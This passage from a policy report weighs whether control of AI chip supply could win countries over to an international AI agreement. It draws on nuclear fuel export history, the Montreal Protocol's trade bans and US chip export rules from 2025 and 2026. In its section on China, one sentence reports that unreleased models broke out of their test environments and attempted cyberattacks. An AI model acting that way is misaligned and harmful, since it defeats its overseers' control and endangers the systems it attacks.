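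The stricter terms came after May 1974, when India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Canada reacted first, demanding new conditions on existing uranium contracts as well as future ones. When Japan and the European Community resisted, it stopped deliveries in 1977, holding up contracts worth more than $300 million. By early 1978 Canada had relaxed the embargo. It had wanted a veto over European reprocessing of Canadian uranium, but for the time being it accepted being consulted beforehand.

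The United States responded with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act, *Public Law 95-242* (1978), which promised reliable supply to countries with effective non-proliferation policies. From March 1980, a buyer without nuclear weapons needed safeguards on all its nuclear activities (full-scope safeguards), even those that used nothing American. The Act also required the president to renegotiate existing agreements to add new conditions. Three years after it passed, GAO found that major trading partners were reluctant to reopen them. The promise of fuel had also lost much of its appeal, because the world was heading for a surplus of enrichment. GAO reported that American plants were running at about 40% of capacity by November 1980.

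India soon tested the Act. The United States had built a power station at Tarapur, near Bombay, and agreed to fuel it. In 1976 campaign groups opposed a fuel shipment because India had neither joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty nor accepted full-scope safeguards. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses such exports, approved the shipment over one member's dissent. In 1980 the commission refused further shipments, but President Carter overruled it, and a Senate motion to block the sale failed by two votes. In 1982 the two countries agreed that France would supply the fuel instead.

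India never accepted full-scope safeguards. It tested nuclear weapons again in 1998, and President Bush still promised in 2005 to work towards full civil nuclear cooperation, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India*. Refusing fuel did not change the policy of India, the country that had prompted the stricter terms.

### How much the hard terms cost

No single data series covers the American share of the enrichment market for the whole period, so the figures below measure different things. The later figures come from Power Magazine and Breakthrough Journal's *Don't Leave Uranium Enrichment to the Private Sector (and Russia)*.

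| Period | What the figure measures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 to 1973 | American share of reactor exports outside the communist countries | 86% |
| 1974 to 1979 | The same | Under 50% |
| Late 1970s | Enrichment demand outside centrally planned economies met under American contracts | About 90% |
| 2024 | American-made share of the enrichment bought by American reactor operators | 19% (Russian 20%, French 18%) |
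| Recent years | Russian state company's share of the world enrichment market | About 40% |

The American share of enrichment was still about 90% when Neff and Jacoby wrote in 1979, because customers had signed long contracts. But Urenco was already delivering, and Eurodif was about to start and would soon have half the capacity of the United States. GAO's *Uranium Enrichment Policies and Operations* (1977) had already used a planning scenario in which the United States won only 35% of the foreign market. Judging American leverage by current sales would have meant overestimating how long it would last, and judging Western leverage by market shares in chipmaking could lead to the same mistake.

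The order of events suggests that most of the loss would have happened without the hard terms. Urenco, Eurodif and the first Soviet contracts all came before the Indian test, so the terms set after the test cannot explain them. The later decline had other causes. The company that took over the American plants failed to develop either centrifuges or laser enrichment, came to rely on Russian uranium under a deal signed in 1993, and went bankrupt. Urenco now owns the only commercial enrichment plant in the United States.

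The terms did some damage to American suppliers, though. In 1976 General Electric made the lowest bid for a South African reactor order but lost to a French group, possibly because it could not guarantee that Washington would license the fuel. GAO judged in 1981 that American companies were at some disadvantage but could not isolate the effect of the Act. Its 1980 report describes non-proliferation policy as one of many influences on buyers, along with technology, price and politics.

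Uncertainty about the terms seems to have driven buyers away more than the terms themselves. When American regulators slowed licensing in 1975 to review sensitive exports more closely, buyers mistook the delay for a ban, and a West German minister cited the delay as a reason to seek independence from foreign energy. Some foreign reactor makers at first saw the new contract terms as a way to push customers into buying American reactors. Neff and Jacoby concluded that using fuel supply as leverage was "at least problematic and perhaps self-defeating", because it could strengthen other countries' desire for independence and be mistaken for an attempt to win a commercial advantage. A government that takes a share of the revenue from its chip exports, as Washington did with the H20 and H200, also invites the suspicion that it is seeking commercial advantage.

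### The safeguards that outlasted the monopoly

New suppliers at first competed by attaching fewer conditions to their sales. In 1975 West Germany agreed to sell Brazil every stage of fuel production, including enrichment, and France negotiated to sell reprocessing plants to South Korea and Pakistan. The supplier governments, including the Soviet Union, began meeting in London that year and agreed on common guidelines, which the IAEA published in 1978. France and West Germany became more cautious about what they exported. In 1992 the group, by then called the Nuclear Suppliers Group, made full-scope safeguards a general condition of supply. This was the United States' main condition, and its rivals adopted it even though the United States had lost its monopoly.

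American efforts to control which technologies other countries used did much worse. President Carter wanted to discourage reprocessing everywhere, but Western Europe and Japan had built their energy plans around it. An international study that 66 countries joined concluded in 1980 that reprocessing was no riskier than the alternatives. Other suppliers could accept safeguards, which were a small burden and protected them from nuclear-armed neighbors, but a rule against reprocessing would have required them to abandon an industry.

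Access to nuclear fuel also can't explain why so few states have left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. By 1981, 112 states without nuclear weapons had ratified it, and many of them had no reactors to fuel. About 190 states belong today, and only North Korea has announced its withdrawal. Most members are safer if their neighbors are members too, which gives them a reason to stay that no fuel supplier can take away. An AI agreement could similarly last if its members came to see unrestricted development elsewhere as a threat to themselves.

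### The Emirati terms and the Saudi ones

The United States obtained its strictest terms long after its monopoly had ended. In a 2009 nuclear cooperation agreement, the United Arab Emirates gave up enrichment and reprocessing and adopted the IAEA's Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider powers to look for undeclared activities. These terms became known as the "gold standard", and leading senators from both parties wanted the same from Saudi Arabia, as the Arms Control Association's *U.S.-Saudi Deal Said to Loosen Nonproliferation Vows* reports.

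Saudi Arabia held out for better terms and got them. The agreement it signed on July 22, 2026 opens a path to enrichment in the kingdom, subject to a two-year joint study of whether enrichment would make commercial sense, according to AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026). The Arms Control Association (2026) says the text would allow enrichment up to 20%, far above what most power reactors use. Instead of the Additional Protocol, which 144 states had in force as of 2025, Saudi Arabia accepted extra American safeguards on the facilities the agreement covers. Its other facilities remain under ordinary IAEA safeguards, which are weaker than the Protocol at finding what a government has not declared.

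As of December 3, 2026, AGSI expected the agreement to take effect later that month, though the new Congress could make it hard to carry out. President Trump has said that cooperation depends on Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords, under which Arab states normalize relations with Israel, but the agreement's text contains no such condition. Washington had given up its main non-proliferation demands and was using its remaining leverage to seek Saudi normalization with Israel instead.

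The larger difference behind the weaker Saudi terms is that the Emirates did not much want enrichment, while Saudi officials have openly threatened to match any Iranian nuclear weapon. Competition among sellers explains less. Riyadh could turn to Russian, Chinese, French or South Korean reactor makers, but the Emirates also had a choice of sellers in 2009, and bought South Korean reactors. Countries are most willing to give up activities they never planned to pursue. If the same holds for chips, the first states to accept limits on AI development will be those with no plans to build advanced AI, and their signatures will be little evidence that the offer can persuade the others.

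Concessions to one buyer can also spread to others. The 2009 agreement entitles the Emirates to terms at least as favorable as those of any other Middle Eastern state without nuclear weapons, so the Emirates could ask to reopen its own deal if one of them got better terms.

### The Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were once standard in refrigerators, air conditioners and spray cans. They destroy the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light from the sun. The Montreal Protocol limited how much of these chemicals its members could make and use, and lowered the limits over time.

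Twenty-four countries initially signed the Montreal Protocol, which restricted trade with non-members in stages. Members had to stop importing ozone-depleting chemicals from non-members in 1990 and stop exporting to them in 1993. The ban later extended to products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators. Non-members could be exempted if they proved they were keeping to the protocol's limits.

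China and India stayed out of the Montreal Protocol at first, arguing that rich countries had caused the damage. In 1990 the members agreed to create a fund to cover the extra cost of switching to other chemicals. Its first budget was $160 million over three years, with another $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Poorer members also had ten more years to comply. Every member state of the United Nations had joined by 2009.

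### Barrett's argument, with numbers

In *Negotiating the Next Climate Change Treaty* (2009), Columbia University economist Scott Barrett attributes the Montreal Protocol's success partly to credible sanctions. According to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*, the treaty's trade ban meant that each country that joined shrank the market left to those outside, until staying out cost more than joining.

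Suppose there are ten identical countries. Cutting pollution costs a country 5 and gives every country, itself included, a benefit of 1. Trade between any two countries is worth 2 to each. Without a trade ban, joining the agreement leaves a country worse off by 4, so none joins, although each would be better off by 5 if all ten did.

Now suppose that members refuse to trade with non-members. If *k* of the other nine countries have joined, the tenth can expect:

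- **If it joins:** (*k* + 1) − 5 + 2*k* = 3*k* − 4
- **If it stays out:** *k* + 2(9 − *k*) = 18 − *k*

| Other countries already in | Payoff from joining | Payoff from staying out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 18 |
| 3 | 5 | 15 |
| 5 | 11 | 13 |
| 6 | 14 | 12 |
| 9 | 23 | 9 |

A country benefits from joining once six others have joined. Members tend to leave when there are fewer than that and outsiders tend to join when there are more, so the treaty ends up with either no members or every country. *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2019) describes this kind of link between trade and a shared benefit as, at best, a coordination game, in which each country does well to follow the others. The trade ban makes full membership stable but doesn't by itself get the first six countries to join.

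The ban also hurts its members, who each lose trade worth 6 when seven countries are in and three are out. When only one country is out, each member loses 2 and the outsider loses 18, so the threat becomes more believable as membership grows. Barrett (2008) warns in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* that strong trade restrictions in a climate treaty might lack credibility and legitimacy, so the argument does not extend to every treaty with a trade clause.

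### Cheap substitutes and the fund

The rival explanation is that countries joined because giving up CFCs turned out to be cheap, and because the fund paid countries that found it expensive. In the example, giving each new member a grant of 3 has the same effect as lowering the cost of cutting pollution by 3. Either makes joining worthwhile once five other countries have joined, instead of six. If the cost fell below 1, every country would cut pollution without a treaty.

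The richest countries had their own reasons to limit ozone-depleting chemicals. In 1988, the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the Montreal Protocol's limits would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring benefits of more than $1 trillion, even if no other country took part. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, promised that year to stop making them. A ban also opened a market for replacements, which chemical companies could sell. Rich members of the treaty ended nearly all CFC production by 1996.

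China and India are the strongest evidence that the fund persuaded countries to join, since the treaty had included the trade rules from 1987 and neither country joined until members offered money. But the import ban took effect in 1990 and the export ban was approaching, so the offer of money coincided with growing trade pressure. *Who will win the ozone game?*, a game-theory study of the treaty, argues that developing countries failed to use their strong bargaining position when negotiating payments. They may have settled for little because they feared the trade ban or because they bargained badly.

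Cheap substitutes were probably the main reason rich countries phased out ozone-depleting chemicals, and China and India would probably not have joined the Montreal Protocol when they did without its fund for developing countries. The clearest contribution of the ban on trade with non-members was to stop companies from moving production outside the treaty and selling back to its members. A haven state would pose the same problem for an AI agreement. We don't know how much the ban could have achieved against a large country determined to stay out, because no such country remained.

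### What carries over to chips

In Barrett's model, each new member adds to the pressure on countries outside, because they lose another trading partner. With a refusal to sell chips, the pressure comes instead from the few states that make the chips and their equipment, and another buyer's joining adds almost nothing. If China began exporting good AI chips from outside an agreement, the penalty for staying out would fall for every country, however many had joined. The proposal by Trager and colleagues to refuse AI products from uncertified states is closer to the Montreal design, because the pressure on outsiders grows with each market that joins.

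Another difference is that substitutes helped the Montreal Protocol but would weaken an AI agreement that relies on Western control of chips. Once a factory had switched to a new refrigerant, it had little reason to return to ozone-depleting chemicals. A Chinese AI chip does the same work as an American one, so it helps a state escape the agreement, and members would keep wanting more compute for as long as the agreement lasted.

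Breaches of an AI agreement would also be harder to find, because a forbidden training run releases nothing into the air. In 2018 scientists measured more of one banned CFC in the air than legal sources could explain, and they later traced much of it to eastern China. Nuclear breaches are harder to detect, and inspectors missed a secret weapons program in Iraq before 1991.

| | Enriched uranium | Ozone-depleting chemicals | Advanced AI chips |
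|---|---|---|---|
| Number of suppliers | One outside the Soviet bloc until the 1970s, then several | Chemical companies in many countries | Very few, spread over several allied countries |
| Speed of substitution | Rival suppliers delivered six to seven years after their founding | Rich members replaced nearly all CFCs within nine years | Chinese chips already exist but are few and weaker; volume production with domestic EUV machines looks unlikely before the late 2030s |
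| Ease of detecting breaches | Moderate: inspectors can account for declared material but may miss secret sites | High: instruments detect the chemicals in the air | Low without chip tracking and inspections |
| Benefits to members | Fuel, technology and some assurance about their neighbors | A protected ozone layer, continued trade and, for poorer members, money | Chips, and less danger from AI if others comply |
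| What kept members in | Security interests and common rules among suppliers | Cheap substitutes, funding and the loss of trade outside | Untested: continued chip supply at first, and later a shared view of the danger if one develops |

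## What chip access buys from countries that host data centers

Since January 2025 the United States has attached conditions to other countries' chip supply in four ways: a worldwide licensing rule, separate deals with Gulf governments, a coalition called Pax Silica, and a rule aimed mainly at Southeast Asia. Most of these countries make no advanced AI chips, so suppliers should find them easier to influence than China. Some would also make good haven states, because they have money, electricity and large data centers.

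### The AI diffusion rule

A week before President Biden left office, the Commerce Department published the AI diffusion rule, formally the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). It required a licence to send advanced AI chips anywhere in the world, but relaxed that requirement to different degrees for three groups of countries.

| Group | Members | Access to advanced AI chips |
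|---|---|---|
| Close allies | 18, including Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea, Taiwan and the United Kingdom | No licence for companies based there, if they certified that they followed certain rules |
| Middle group | Every country in neither of the other groups, including India, Israel, Poland, Malaysia and the Gulf states | About 50,000 chips per country for 2025 to 2027, and more for approved companies |
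| Arms-embargoed countries and Macau | 23, including China, Russia and Iran | Existing restrictions continued |

The rule measured these allowances in total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of the numbers it handles. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* puts the country allowance at 790 million TPP, or roughly 50,000 high-end chips. A company in the middle group could also buy up to about 1,700 Nvidia H100s a year without a licence. The Carnegie Endowment thought this too generous because a buyer could set up several shell companies and use the allowance for each.

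A government could double its country's chip allowance by signing an arrangement with the United States on export controls, clean energy and technology security, according to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Individual companies could earn much higher limits. For example, G42, an Emirati technology company, would have had to make verifiable commitments on physical and cyber security and promise not to use the chips to violate human rights, for instance through mass surveillance (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

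The rule is the closest any American offer has come to exchanging chips for limits on AI development. It also controlled the export of unpublished models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Companies in allied countries had to certify that they would not rent enough computing power to train such a model to anyone outside the allied group without American permission. The Bureau wanted buyers in the middle group to be able to develop all but the most advanced models. It set this limit partly for safety, because slower diffusion would leave time to understand each generation's risks and develop protections before the largest clusters spread.

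But the rule did not limit what American developers could train at home. An AI agreement would have to bind the supplier too, or buyers could fairly call it a cartel.

The rule also offended friendly countries. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* describes bitterness in Poland and the Baltic states, which belong to NATO but not to the rule's allied group. India and Israel complained too. The Carnegie Endowment criticized the rule for not mentioning any way to move from the middle group to the allied one, and thought a clear path would increase American leverage and reduce resentment. The treaty proposals avoid this problem because any state could qualify by accepting the terms.

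The Trump administration announced in May 2025, days before companies had to comply, that it would not enforce the rule, so no government had to decide whether another 50,000 chips were worth an agreement with Washington. The administration formally repealed the rule in November 2026.

### The deals with the Emirates and Saudi Arabia

Washington turned instead to individual deals, an approach the Carnegie Endowment had called "bilateral horse-trading". On a visit to the Gulf in May 2025, President Trump announced large chip sales. Reuters reported a preliminary understanding that the Emirates could import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, a fifth for G42 and the rest for American companies operating there. Nvidia announced that Humain, an AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, would install several hundred thousand chips over five years.

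The approvals of the following six months were much smaller.

| Buyer | Announced in May 2025 | Position in November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| G42 | About 100,000 chips a year | Licences for the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s |
| American companies in the Emirates | About 400,000 chips a year | Microsoft had the equivalent of about 7,000 H100s there and licences for about 19,000 more |
| Humain | Several hundred thousand chips over five years | Licences for the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s |

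Only Microsoft's 7,000 chips had already been delivered. Microsoft gave its totals in A100s, an older Nvidia chip about a third as fast as the H100. G42's licences covered about a third of what it had expected for a single year.

The Commerce Department made the licences conditional on strict security and reporting requirements. The Emirati government had promised to align its national security rules with American ones, to prevent diversion, and to build or finance data centers in the United States at least as large as those in the Emirates. G42 had made its largest concession earlier, when it removed Chinese equipment and sold its stakes in Chinese companies before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. None of the announced terms limited the models that anyone could train with the chips.

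G42's break with its Chinese suppliers is good evidence that chip access can change what a foreign company does, though those suppliers could not have provided anything like the chips it wanted. The Carnegie Endowment thought Washington should ask for more, including an end to Gulf investment in China's AI and chip industries.

It also warned that the United States might trade a strategic technology for concessions that would later look minor, such as larger purchases of American soybeans. Gulf investment is worth far more than soybean purchases, but it creates a similar problem for an AI agreement, because a buyer that has already invested in exchange for chips will resist having to accept limits on AI as well.

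Individual deals are also slow. The Biden administration needed months to help broker the agreement between Microsoft and G42, and never reached a broader one with the Emirati government. The Carnegie Endowment doubted that the Commerce and State Departments could handle dozens of such negotiations at once. Standard terms would work better for an agreement that needs many members quickly.

### Pax Silica and China's rival organization

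Washington launched Pax Silica in late 2025 to secure the supply of AI models, chips and critical minerals. *The US is about to tell 35 countries to choose* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that about two dozen countries had joined by August 2026, including Japan, Australia, South Korea and Kazakhstan. The framework is not binding, but members can take part in joint AI investments and are encouraged to coordinate export controls. A larger group of 35 countries took on even weaker obligations in June 2026, when they signed an American "AI Opportunity Statement" that expresses a shared vision with the United States.

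China has its own organization, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which 29 countries signed an agreement to found in Shanghai in July 2026. *US AI take-sides push risks tech split* (Qi and Yin, 2026), an article in the state newspaper Global Times, describes its purpose as promoting international cooperation and governance so that AI is beneficial, safe and fair. China has also promised developing countries 5,000 places in AI training and seminar programs over five years. Training places cost China much less than advanced chips, which its own developers are short of.

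Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June 2026 and then joined the Chinese organization. It is the only country known to have joined both. This alarmed Washington, partly because Kazakhstan has large reserves of minerals used in advanced chips. In August, Reuters saw a draft State Department letter telling the 35 signatories that they could not combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflicted with American ones. The draft did not name China, but it warned that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing." Reuters could not establish when the department would send the letter or whether officials would change it first.

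Chinese commentators called the demand a futile gamble. Li Yong of the China Society for WTO Studies told Qi and Yin that no country wants a chip industry run entirely on American terms. State media have an interest in that conclusion, but Kazakhstan's choice fits a narrower claim, that a country with something both sides want will try to belong to both groups.

The threat of exclusion is also fairly weak. Stanciuc lists joint investment among the benefits of membership, but not a guaranteed supply of chips, so expulsion would hurt a member less than losing its chip supplier would. The demand for exclusive membership could also hinder an AI agreement. An agreement to limit the most advanced AI would need China to join or at least cooperate, and countries that have promised to stay out of Chinese-led bodies would be poorly placed to bring the two sides together.

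### The rule of November 2026

Until November 2026, American export controls had a large gap. Chinese companies needed a licence to import the best chips, and since late 2023 so did their subsidiaries in other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security reaffirmed the rule for subsidiaries in May 2026, according to CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D5 and Macau* (2026). But Chinese companies could rent the same chips from a data center in Malaysia or Thailand. The Bureau had decided in 2009 that its export rules did not cover the sale of computing power over a network, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

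The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since November 19, 2026, narrows the gap with two new licence requirements:

- **Chips for five countries.** Exporters need a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the Bureau sees an unacceptable risk of diversion. Chips for companies with an American headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments.
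- **Chips for data centers that serve Chinese companies.** Anywhere in the world, an exporter needs a licence if it knows that a data center will use the chips to provide significant computing power to companies based in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. A data center that takes on such customers later needs one too. Those that already had such customers must obtain a licence by mid-February 2027 or risk losing future supplies.

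Morrison Foerster gives the threshold for "significant" as 12 million TPP, or about 760 high-end chips by Perkins Coie's conversion. At the speed assumed in the worked example below, 760 chips would need more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations, so the limit is far below what a developer needs for a very large training run today. But the limit applies separately to each data center or group of linked ones, so a Chinese company could rent several hundred chips in each of many unconnected data centers. Better methods for training a model across scattered sites would make those chips more useful.

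Because American companies are exempt from the licence requirement, Washington doesn't need promises from the host government. American regulators can fine or prosecute an American company over chips it owns in Malaysia, whatever the Malaysian authorities do. The host country still gets the data center, but local companies have to apply for a licence that their American competitors don't need.

The Bureau also holds host governments responsible for enforcement. It will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and may respond with import restrictions, further licence requirements or a lower status in the American export control system. An AI agreement would likewise hold a state responsible for who uses the computing power on its territory and for what, but a treaty would need that state's consent. Washington did not need consent for these rules, which it published on a Monday and put into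 force that Thursday.

The US government was acting for its own reasons. The Commerce Department was under pressure over reports that it had ignored chip smuggling, and President Trump was leaving to meet President Xi, according to The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026).

### How Malaysia and Singapore responded

Malaysia has the most public dispute with Washington over the rule. It has attracted nearly $100 billion of data center investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). On November 18, the day before the rule took effect, trade minister Johari Abdul Ghani said data centers must comply. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reports that he also asked Washington for clarification and planned to notify 117 approved data center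 projects of the requirements.

Two weeks later Johari told parliament that Malaysia was struggling to enforce the rule because it had no proper records of who was buying the chips. He asked the United States for the names of companies importing Nvidia's advanced chips, according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026). An AI agreement would need the same information from every member. Belfield's proposed registry of chip owners would provide it, but Malaysia's request suggests that even a cooperative government would start with very little of it.

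Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim limited that cooperation. On December 1 he accepted a condition that chips made in Malaysia by American companies go only to the United States. He refused any condition that would stop Chinese companies from investing in Malaysia and making chips for their own market, as The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) reports. These terms cover chips made in Malaysia, while the November rule covers chips sent there. Still, they show that Anwar will let Washington set terms for American companies' products but not for Malaysia's business with China.

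On December 6 Malaysian Prime Minister Anwar sent two ministers to ask chip manufacturers how US chip restrictions would affect them, and said tens of thousands of jobs were at stake. He had raised the matter with Singapore's prime minister and argued that a common position among Southeast Asian countries would strengthen their case, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian PM Anwar wants ministers to assess impact of US chip restrictions* (2026). Washington can more easily threaten one host country when American companies could build in the country next door. Singapore's response was more reserved, and EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026) reported that it was reviewing the rule.

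Malaysia's quick compliance suggests that the United States has strong leverage over it, but chips are only part of that leverage. Anwar also mentioned exports to the United States worth 100 billion ringgit, which the threatened import restrictions could damage. A Dutch or Taiwanese government that controlled only the chip supply might have secured less compliance.

### How far these terms resemble an AI agreement

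| | Security | Investment | Alignment against China | AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion rule | Protection of data centers and reporting | American cloud companies had to keep most of their chips at home | Export controls in line with American ones | Barriers to training the most advanced models outside the allied group |
| Gulf deals | Protection against diversion and reporting | Large investments in American data centers | Less Chinese equipment and investment | None announced |
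| Pax Silica | Safer supply chains | Joint projects | Coordinated export controls and, in the draft letter, no membership of China's organization | None reported |
| November 2026 rule | Checks on customers and action against diversion | None, though American companies need no licence in the five countries | Little computing power for Chinese companies without a licence | None |

Of the four arrangements, only the diffusion rule limited AI development, as an AI agreement would. It restricted chips and rented compute instead of asking governments to pass laws. None of the four restricts American developers. The stated purpose was narrower in November 2026 than in January 2025. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes a measure to stop companies from using foreign data centers to get around existing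 restrictions.

The chip rules resemble an AI agreement more closely in how they are enforced. Data centers must now find out who ultimately owns their customers and get permission before making certain changes in how they use their chips. The November rule exempts the commercial recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies run, but to use the exemption, a data center has to know what its Chinese customer is computing. Inspectors under an AI agreement would need to know the same about every large customer.

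How buyers see the checks depends partly on who does them, though. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai discusses another American draft, which would review larger orders more strictly. It objects that even the light requirements for small purchases would draw buyers around the world into an American regulatory network. Buyers might make the same complaint about an AI agreement if American officials ran the inspections, and might be less likely to if an international body did.

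Washington has not asked these countries to limit their own AI development, so their record doesn't show that they would refuse. Malaysia might find it easier to promise a ban on training the most advanced models than to break with China, because it has no leading AI developer to restrain and a great deal of Chinese trade and investment to lose. The Emirates have greater ambitions in AI and would probably want more in return.

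### What these countries could get without American approval

A host country's bargaining position depends on the best supply of compute it could get if it refused the terms. Huawei is the obvious alternative, but its known offers have been small. Bloomberg reported in July 2025 that Huawei was offering potential customers in the Gulf and Thailand a few thousand older AI chips and had closed no deals. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced plans to install 3,000 Huawei chips, then withdrew the statement. In its analysis of the diffusion rule, CSIS judged that Huawei could not replace Nvidia in the short term.

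Huawei could not supply Malaysia's whole data center industry, but it might be able to supply one haven. The cluster in the example below would take less than 4% of the computing power that Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in 2026. But Beijing would have to send those chips abroad while Chinese developers wanted them, and DeepSeek's trouble with Huawei hardware suggests training on them would be difficult. Beijing's priorities, more than China's production capacity, are therefore the main obstacle to a Chinese-supplied haven.

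Rented computing power is a poor way to escape American terms, even though it is plentiful, because American companies own most of it and the US government could order them to cut a customer off.

Chips already installed give a country more independence, and Malaysia's 117 approved projects could hold a very large number of them. The November rule gives the United States legal authority over changes in how they are used, but no way to switch them off. American owners would probably obey the US government unless the host government seized the chips.

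Diversion adds an unknown number of chips. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced AI chips into China in 2024, with a central figure of 140,000. That range is too wide for precise conclusions, but the central figure is more than four times what the haven in the example needs. Smuggled chips are usually spread among many buyers, which would make it harder to assemble them into a single large cluster.

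Controls on one country can also shift smuggling to another. The Carnegie Endowment predicted in May 2025 that stricter rules for Southeast Asia would push smuggling to India, other parts of Asia or Latin America. The November rule covers Brazil, which fits the prediction, although the listing shows only that the Bureau sees a risk there.

### How many chips a haven needs

Suppose a developer moves to a haven state to train a model with 10²⁶ operations, the amount at which the diffusion rule's controls on models began. The number of chips it needs is

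N = C ÷ (t × r)

where C is the number of operations, t is the time available in seconds and r is the number of operations each chip performs per second. An H100 manages about 4 × 10¹⁴ in a real training run, or some 40% of its theoretical maximum. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so the developer needs about 32,000 chips. At the 2025 price of roughly $31,000 per chip, they would cost about $1 billion.

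A developer that took a year could do the same work with about 8,000 chips. Refusing to sell more chips to a state that already had a few thousand would therefore delay it but might not stop it.

Better algorithms reduce the number further. Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed for a given performance in language models had halved about every eight months, with a range of five to fourteen months. The central estimate implies a nearly threefold reduction each year, close to the rate that Scher and colleagues assume, and the range implies a reduction of 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold.

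| Annual reduction in computation needed | Chips needed now | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 32,000 | 16,000 | 8,000 | 4,000 |
| Threefold | 32,000 | 10,700 | 3,600 | 1,200 |
| Fivefold | 32,000 | 6,400 | 1,300 | 260 |

At the threefold rate, a cluster that cost $1 billion at the start would cost about $37 million after three years, even if chips became no cheaper or faster. The diffusion rule let a single company buy 1,700 chips each year without a licence, which would then be more than enough for the cluster.

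A small haven may not get the full benefit of this progress. Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that much of the measured progress came from methods that help most in very large training runs, and that small models had improved far more slowly. The haven's developers would also have to know the latest methods, which leading companies increasingly keep secret. But both studies rely largely on models released before AI systems began doing much of the research at leading companies, so progress may now be faster than threefold. A rate as low as twofold or as high as fivefold would not be surprising.

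The example also assumes that 10²⁶ operations are enough to train a dangerous system. The largest training runs had passed that amount by 2025, so a haven with 1,200 chips in three years' time would reproduce an older level of capability while the leading developers moved further ahead. This would still defeat a ban on systems at that older level.

How well chip supply works as a barrier depends heavily on where the agreement sets its limit. If dangerous systems need 10²⁸ operations, a country sheltering a prohibited training run would need 3.2 million H100s for 90 days, and no country could collect that many without the suppliers noticing. Scher and colleagues propose a limit of 10²⁴, which about 320 H100s would reach in the same time, and many states already have more than that.

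The 760-chip threshold in the November rule has the same problem. If the computation needed falls threefold a year, then in about three and a half years 760 chips could take 90 days to reproduce the result of a run that needs 10²⁶ operations today. Washington could lower the threshold, but each reduction would extend the rule to more small data centers and make it harder to enforce. Washington would then have to rely more on host governments such as Malaysia's, which would need to know where the chips are and want to stop their misuse.

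## Whether chip controls could bring China into an agreement

China is the only country besides the United States with developers close to the most advanced AI, so an agreement to limit that AI would achieve little without China. But chip suppliers have less influence over China than over any other buyer, because it makes some AI chips of its own, its government can stop Chinese companies from buying foreign ones, and it can withhold materials that American factories need.

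In the autumn of 2026, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI all called for slower development of the most advanced AI. Unreleased models had recently broken out of their test environments and attempted cyberattacks. The calls led to serious debate about a pacing agreement, which would limit how fast countries develop the most advanced AI. Supporters of such an agreement disagree about what to do with China's chip supply, and other people would sell chips to China or end the controls for other reasons.

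### Four positions

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China: Trade Throttling for Pacing* (2026), Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib propose using the controls as a threat. They argue that China will not agree to a pacing deal that puts it permanently in second place, so the United States should be ready to threaten to throttle China's AI development to push both countries into slowing down together. Washington would give up the throttling in exchange for China accepting the pacing.

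Such a deal may or may not leave China in second place, depending on the kind of limit. Suppose the United States is six months ahead. If a shared speed limit halves both countries' pace, China will need twelve months instead of six to reach the current American level. Under a shared ceiling, American developers would stop at an agreed level of capability, and Chinese developers would catch up when they reached it. A ceiling is easier for China to accept, but the United States would give up its lead.

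Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants cooperation with China without giving up the chip controls. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposes three steps. AI companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He doubts the last step will be easy, partly because compliance is hard to verify. In the same essay, he asked Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China", as Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. In November, Amodei again called for coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

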